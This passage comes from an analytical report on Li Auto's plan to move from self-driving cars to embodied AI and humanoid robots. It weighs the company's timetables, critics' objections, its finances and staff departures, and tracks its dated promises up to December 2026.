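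Li Auto also has to balance caution against speed. Users complained that the new L9 Livis accelerated sluggishly and was timid in traffic, according to a 凤凰网 account of a June 2026 press briefing. Xie Yan, the chief technology officer, promised a more assertive version. 孙 reports that the company planned a December update to make the car safer and more efficient than human drivers, with reactions 56% faster. Quick reactions help, but reaction time doesn't measure whether the car makes the right decisions.

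Li Xiang does not discuss wider risks from AGI, such as misuse or loss of human control, in the December 2024 interview or in the reports of these later speeches.

### The timetable of May 2026

In a podcast with Luo Yonghao, Li Xiang called self-driving the first half of embodied intelligence and general humanoid robots the second. Gasgoo gives his full timetable:

| Period | Expected stage |
|---|---|
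| 2018–2023 | L2 driver assistance |
| 2023–2028 | L3 |
| 2028–2033 | L4 |
| 2030–2035 | Humanoids with the general abilities of a 6-year-old |
| 2035–2040 | Humanoids comparable to a 12-year-old |
| From 2040 until about the arrival of AGI | Humanoids comparable to an 18-year-old adult |

The dates for L4 are looser than what he told staff in January. Gasgoo reports that he said then that L4 was certain to arrive by 2028. The two timelines agree only if 2028 is when the first L4 cars appear. The humanoids start in 2030, three years before the L4 period ends, so he no longer expected to finish L4 before starting on humanoids.

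Age is a poor measure of a robot's ability. A six-year-old can pick a toy out of a crowded box, which is hard for a robot, but can't do long division, which is trivial for any computer. Without a list of tasks, nobody could tell in 2035 whether Li Auto had met the target. It is easier to check whether the company meets its dates for driving, because L3 and L4 have definitions.

### Does driving carry over to handling things?

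The plan depends on skills from cars being useful in robots. In June 2026, Zhan Kun, who leads Li Auto's foundation models, told reporters that a robot's work consists of interacting with people, moving around and manipulating objects. According to Wallstreetcn, he thought it very likely that the car's language abilities, including conversation, reasoning and long-range planning, would transfer directly. Ashok Elluswamy, who heads self-driving at Tesla, went further that month, describing self-driving, Tesla's Optimus humanoid and software agents as one foundation model in different bodies.

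The difficulty, under Zhan's division, is that a car has to move and its voice assistant has to interact, but nothing in a car manipulates objects. Li Xiang makes the same point when he argues that a car is simple because it avoids contact. The more this sets driving apart from other robot tasks, the less a robot can learn about manipulation from driving.

The roboticist and iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks explained why manual skills may be hard for robots to learn in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He argued that human hands rely on a rich sense of touch, and that companies training humanoids mainly on video are not collecting the data they need. A camera can record a hand closing around an egg, but not how hard the fingers press. Driving footage also lacks this data.

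Li Auto has had trouble reusing data even between its own cars. When a shareholder complained in May 2026 that drivers could hardly notice any improvement in the software, Li Xiang replied that the new chip and platform could not use camera data from the previous generation to develop the next model, 孙 reports. The company had to collect new recordings at a higher frame rate. Moving from cars to robots with hands will surely make much more of the old driving data unsuitable, because it is a bigger change than replacing the cameras and chip.

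Methods transfer from cars to other robots more easily than data does. Huang and colleagues compare their design with pi-0, a model for robot arms, and outline how theirs could be adapted to other kinds of robot, though they leave that to future work. Li Auto can also reuse its chips, its simulation tools and its experience of running large models on a machine with limited power. Tesla and XPeng have these advantages too.

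A fair test would be to train two versions of a robot model, one with driving data and one without, and compare how well they handle objects. Li Auto has published no such comparison. In the meantime, its wheeled robot is a sensible place to begin. Li Xiang expects the first big market for humanoids to be factory work that combines carrying goods with picking them up and putting them down. He thinks a simple arm will be enough for this work, and a wheeled robot would do about half of it, the carrying, by driving.

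## The sceptics' case and the record so far

The main criticisms of Li Xiang's plan are that AI distracts Li Auto from selling cars, that "embodied intelligence" is a new label for ordinary smart-car features, and that the company lacks the money and people to carry out the plan. Poor results in 2025 strengthened these criticisms. Sales fell 18.8% to 406,000 cars and the company made an operating loss of 520 million yuan, according to Caixin's *Li Auto Leans on 'Embodied AI' to Market New SUV* (2026).

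### "Carmakers should just focus on building cars"

On 26 January 2026, Li Xiang called staff to an online meeting at short notice and spent most of its nearly two hours on where AI was heading. He called 2026 the last chance to become a leader in AI, promised L4 by 2028 and said at most three companies would have the full set of technologies. He also announced that Li Auto would build humanoid robots and launch products soon, according to Gasgoo's *Li Auto Uses Two Hours, Chasing AI's "Last Bus"*.

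Many employees wrote on the company's internal network that they had not understood him or did not see the point of the meeting. The Chinese business paper 21jingji quoted one who wanted to hear about the company's most urgent tasks and its overall strategy for 2026. "Right now, AI-related content isn't my priority," the employee said, in EVMagz's English version.

The timing explains much of this reaction. Li Auto had just told Gasgoo that reports of its plan to close about 100 weak stores were "basically accurate". Its deliveries fell 38% from a year earlier in October 2025, to 31,767, and that was the first month in which both NIO and XPeng outsold it. By the end of October it had reached only 51.4% of its sales target for the year, 雷 reports.

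Sun Shaojun, an industry analyst who founded Carfans, told Gasgoo that Li Xiang had presented a vision with no specific targets to a team used to short-term goals. At the meeting, the company also reorganised research into teams for foundation models, software and hardware, with cars and robots both under hardware. An unnamed insider said that an engineer tuning the L9's chassis might conclude that cars were now one product among several, and that a programmer working on city NOA would depend on what the foundation model team gave him.

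Li Xiang addressed the complaint in a June 2026 post quoted by Gasgoo. He predicted that people who watched his next launch event would think Li Auto was "doubling down on our core business". He has also said that he spends 70% of his time on cars, but outsiders cannot check this figure.

He had made the fuller argument on the November 2025 earnings call, according to the Chinese transcript that 新浪网 published. He said that if the product is only an electric car, companies compete over 20 kilometres of range or two centimetres of length, cut prices and copy proven designs such as his own L9, so spending on better sensors and models is a waste. He wanted a product that rivals could not copy so easily. This is a good reason for a carmaker to invest in self-driving, but it doesn't justify humanoid robots. Gasgoo counts at least 17 large carmakers that have announced robotics projects, which makes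 Li Auto's less unusual but doesn't make it more likely to make money.

The evidence suggests that Li Auto's problems in 2025 came mostly from its cars. Sun blamed two electric models that sold below expectations, the MEGA people carrier and the i8. He said rescuing the car business distracted Li Xiang from AI, not the reverse. Li Auto also recalled 11,424 MEGAs after a fire, and used batteries meant for new cars as replacements.

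Li Auto did spend heavily on AI in 2025, about ten times its operating loss for the year. But part of that money paid for driver assistance in cars already on sale, and Gasgoo reported that the VLA system's monthly usage rate was 80% by the end of the year.

Sales have since stopped falling but have not recovered. Li Auto delivered about 293,000 cars in the first nine months of 2026, 1.2% fewer than in the same period of 2025, according to 凤凰网财经's *理想汽车亏损收窄至3.1亿，年底两月月均交付需超4万辆* (2026). If it meets its fourth-quarter forecast, it will deliver between 403,000 and 408,000 cars for the year, almost the same as in 2025. Leapmotor, a rival that sells cheaper cars, increased deliveries by 78% in the third quarter. So far AI has not brought Li Auto the buyers that Li Xiang's argument requires.

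### Old wine in new bottles?

Li Auto held the launch event that Li Xiang had promised, called Livis Day, in Beijing on 15 June 2026. Li Auto presented its own chip, new language models, the Mach VLA driving system and a year's schedule of software updates. Li Xiang wrote that day that many people knew the company for "fridges, color TVs, and big sofas", and he wanted them to remember it for something else.

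A week later, Gasgoo asked in a heading whether Li Auto's embodied AI was "old wine in new bottles". Gasgoo found the driving features unremarkable compared with those of other carmakers. It called the concept somewhat "abstract" next to XPeng's humanoid robot, which had walked a catwalk, and described the event as partly a roadshow for investors and talent.

Gasgoo also pointed to the share price, which fell 1.5% on 16 June and 3.75% the next day. Two days of trading are weak evidence, especially without a comparison with the rest of the market, and the shares had risen more than 2% before US trading opened on the day of the event. Over a longer period, the shares fell further. In Hong Kong they peaked at HK$76.85 on 14 May, the day before Li Auto launched the new L9 as its first embodied AI product, and by 25 November they stood at HK$42.40, about 35% below their level at the start of the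 year. Dow Jones' *Li Auto Stuck in Red Despite Sales Growth* (2026) attributes the year's decline to doubts about profit, so the decline is poor evidence of what investors think of the AI label.

One repeat customer, who owns an L8 and an i6, told Gasgoo that Li Auto was "leagues ahead" in smart driving and that his third car would also be a Li Auto. But users of the new L9 had complained that it drove too cautiously in traffic.

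Li Xiang agrees with part of the criticism. At the launch he said that today's smart cars are not really intelligent, because they only perform set functions, according to 凤凰网科技's *理想汽车宣布下半年马赫VLA能力持续进化，Q4对齐特斯拉FSD V14* (2026). On the November 2025 call he had mocked carmakers for copying phone apps onto the dashboard and adding ever larger language models, as if people bought cars to write code in them. His own cars were supposed to act without being told.

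Li Auto's OTA 9.2 update, released on 6 November 2026, only partly fits this description. *理想OTA 9.2重磅升级* (十三号胡同, 2026) lists two new "agents" in the cabin. One plans a route with several stops from a single spoken sentence, and the other adjusts the seats, lights and air conditioning together. Both wait for an instruction, so the sceptics are right about the label here. The update also adds Apple CarPlay, which puts a phone's functions on the dashboard. The driving software is closer to what Li Xiang described. When the car meets another in a narrow lane, it checks whether there is room to pass and reverses to let the other through if there isn't.

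### The software promised for the second half of 2026

At the June launch, Li Auto promised to release a new version of Mach VLA in the third quarter and to match version 14 of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), in the fourth.

Li Auto kept the first promise. On 10 September Li Xiang announced that Mach VLA 2.0 had started rolling out to existing cars with AD Max, the company's higher driver-assistance package, and would reach nearly a million owners, according to 第一财经's *理想汽车李想：马赫VLA 2.0开始陆续推送至已交付AD Max车型* (2026).

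Engineers had to adapt the model separately for the two generations of Nvidia chip in the older cars, Orin-X and Thor-U, according to 李浩's column for DoNews. Orin-X works best with 8-bit whole numbers, which are evenly spaced. Thor-U can also use 8-bit floating-point numbers, whose spacing widens as they get larger. They therefore had to decide for each chip how to round the model's numbers and which parts of the model needed more precision. Li Xiang said the team had spent several months on this work, on training smaller models to imitate the large one, and on testing.

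The gap between old and new cars soon reopened. OTA 9.2 added Mach VLA 2.5 and a vision encoder called 3D ViT to newer cars. The November update for older cars did not include the encoder, according to *理想OTA8.7更新，高效模式与离车泊入升级，3Dvit和Carplay未上车* by the blogger 奇闻风向标 (2026).

In November 2025 Li Xiang said that existing perception models worked reliably only to a little over 100 metres. He said the 3D ViT encoder would increase this range two or three times and eliminate more than half of the common problems in driver assistance. 十三号胡同 reports that the released version has a range of 300 metres, which matches that promise but falls short of the 500 metres he claimed for MindVLA-o1 in March 2026. 十三号胡同 gives no figures on how many of the common problems remain.

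Li Auto has yet to show that it has kept its promise to match Tesla, and less than four weeks of the quarter remain. It demonstrated OTA 9.2 in a livestream from Guangzhou on 24 November. The blogger 元气补给占 (2026), in *理想广州直播OTA 9.2辅助驾驶 复杂路口施工改道实测*, highlighted clips of junctions under flyovers, roadworks and narrow streets full of scooters. He wrote that the experience was gradually improving after the switch to the new architecture, and that more complete versions would follow. The review is friendly, but it describes a system still in development and does not compare it with Tesla.

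Another blogger, 大学生小青年 (2026), in *理想汽车基座模型负责人：三季度给AD*, had objected in June that nobody could measure parity because no international standard exists. This is too pessimistic, since a tester could drive both cars over the same routes many times and count how often the driver has to step in. But Li Auto named a rival's product as its target without saying which measure it would use, so it can declare success on almost any result.

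Its launch figures also need checking. 凤凰网科技 repeats the claim that Mach VLA responds faster than a Formula 1 driver, but gives response times of 0.28 seconds for the system and 0.25 seconds for the driver. By the same figures, the system is faster than an ordinary person, who takes 0.45 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels just under six metres in the 0.17 seconds saved, which matches the shorter stopping distance Li Auto advertised.

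### Does Li Auto have the money?

The company's first loss in 11 quarters came in the third quarter of 2025.

| Quarter | Cars delivered | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net loss (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | about 93,000 | 27.4 | 0.62 |
| Q1 2026 | 95,142 | 23.0 | 2.3 |
| Q2 2026 | 98,330 | 25.7 | 1.71 |
| Q3 2026 | 99,964 | 28.8 | 0.31 |

The loss of 624 million yuan in that first quarter included about 1.1 billion set aside for the MEGA recall, as 雷 points out, so Li Auto would otherwise have made a profit. Li Xiang still treated the loss as a sign of deeper trouble. He told investors that for three years he had tried to run the company through professional managers, as Apple and Microsoft do, and that it had become a worse and worse version of itself. He argued that this kind of management suits a secure leader in a stable industry, and that Li Auto had neither a secure position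 nor a stable industry.

From the fourth quarter of 2025, Li went back to managing Li Auto like a start-up. He wanted long conversations instead of reports, and a job that had cost ten yuan the year before to cost eight, which would free money for investments with no early return. Results worsened before they improved, and it is hard to separate the effect of the new management style from that of new models.

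Li Auto attributes its improved margin in the third quarter of 2026 to the mix of cars it sold. It had begun delivering a new MEGA at 509,800 yuan and the i9, a large electric SUV, at 369,800 yuan. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was 1.96 billion yuan. 凤凰网财经 reports that this improved from a year earlier mainly because Li Auto paid less for inventory, a saving that may not recur. Dow Jones reports that analysts had expected a loss about three times as large as the actual one. Management expects a profit in the fourth quarter.

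Li Auto can afford its present AI budget for some time. At the end of September it held 88.2 billion yuan in cash, deposits and similar investments, against planned research and development spending of about 12 billion for 2026. It spent 3.12 billion of that research budget in the third quarter, according to 快科技's *理想Q3营收288.3亿！交付99964辆 20万以上新能源销量第一* (2026). Since March it has also bought back about 694 million dollars' worth of its own shares (roughly 4.6 billion yuan), which is not much less than a year's AI spending. A company short of research money would be unlikely to do that. The reserves are shrinking, though, and Li Auto will need profits to sustain the plan until 2030.

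### Who has left, and what the others built

There is more evidence for the worry about losing staff. Gasgoo reports that several senior executives have left since the middle of 2025, and that the self-driving team lost the most. At the January meeting, Li Xiang said he would consider rehiring people who had gone to robotics start-ups.

Chen Wei was Li Auto's chief AI scientist and ran its foundation model department. He and Zhang Xiao, a former product line president, founded Xieyue Intelligence, which is developing robots for the home. Gasgoo's *Former Li Auto AI Executive Launches Embodied AI Startup* (2026) describes a plan to start in hotels and nursing homes before moving to household work such as laundry and cleaning. In September 2026 the start-up raised hundreds of millions of yuan in its second funding round in seven months.

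Li Auto co-led Xieyue's first funding round, so it has kept a financial interest in the work. But the man who led its foundation models is now working on machines for the home at another company, which is awkward because the last stage of AGI, in Li Xiang's account, is an AI that runs a household.

The best evidence against the sceptics is the Mach M100, the chip that runs the AI models in Li Auto's newest cars. In November 2025 Xie Yan, the chief technology officer, said it was in large-scale system tests and would go on sale in cars in 2026. He expected its performance relative to cost to be at least three times that of the best chips then available. Li Auto had delivered more than 50,000 of the chips by late August 2026, according to 新浪网. *理想汽车Q3毛利率环比回升、营收同比增长5.4%* (孙, 2026) reports that it had fitted more than 210,000 by 25 November. The number of cars is smaller, because the top version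 of the L9 has two of the chips.

Li Auto still has capable engineers, since it designed a chip, put it into mass production on time and moved its driving software onto it. But the chip is not evidence that the company can replace the people who trained its models. The cost advantage is Xie's own estimate.

### Factory robots first

On the earnings call of 25 November 2026, Li Auto's president, Ma Donghui, set out a cautious plan for robots. The company expects to put several hundred wheeled robots into factories in 2027, starting with plants that make cars and parts. These plants have many repetitive and tiring jobs, and assigning workers gets harder as one line makes more models. Ma said suppliers also want such robots. Working at the pace of a real production line would test how capable and reliable the robots are.

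Research on two-legged humanoids, including work on joints and whole-body movement, remains longer-term. According to 孙, Ma said Li Auto was in no hurry to sell a robot to consumers and would spend research money first on driving, chips, batteries and motors.

This is a better answer to the first objection than any Li Xiang gave in January, because everything on Ma's list goes into a car. It is also more cautious in tone than the meeting where Li Xiang promised robot products soon. The sceptics have won part of the argument about priorities, at least for now. A few hundred robots in factories could give Li Auto its first real data on handling objects, but little practice in homes.

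### Dated promises and their state on 5 December 2026

| Made | Promise | State |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | City NOA with end-to-end training starts to reach the road at the end of 2023 | Late: full release in October 2024 |
| January 2023 | World leader in AI by 2030 | Not due; no agreed measure |
| December 2024 | Language model in China's top three, by 2025 in one translation | No ranking supports it |
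| November 2025 | M100 chip in cars in 2026 | Kept: over 210,000 fitted |
| January 2026 | L4 by 2028 at the latest | Not due |
| June 2026 | New Mach VLA in the third quarter | Kept: rollout began on 10 September |
| June 2026 | Match Tesla's FSD V14 in the fourth quarter | Open: version 2.5 released, parity not shown |
| June 2026 | December update makes the car safer and more efficient than human drivers | Due this month |
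| November 2026 | Profit in the fourth quarter | Results not yet out |
| November 2026 | Hundreds of wheeled robots in factories in 2027 | Not due |
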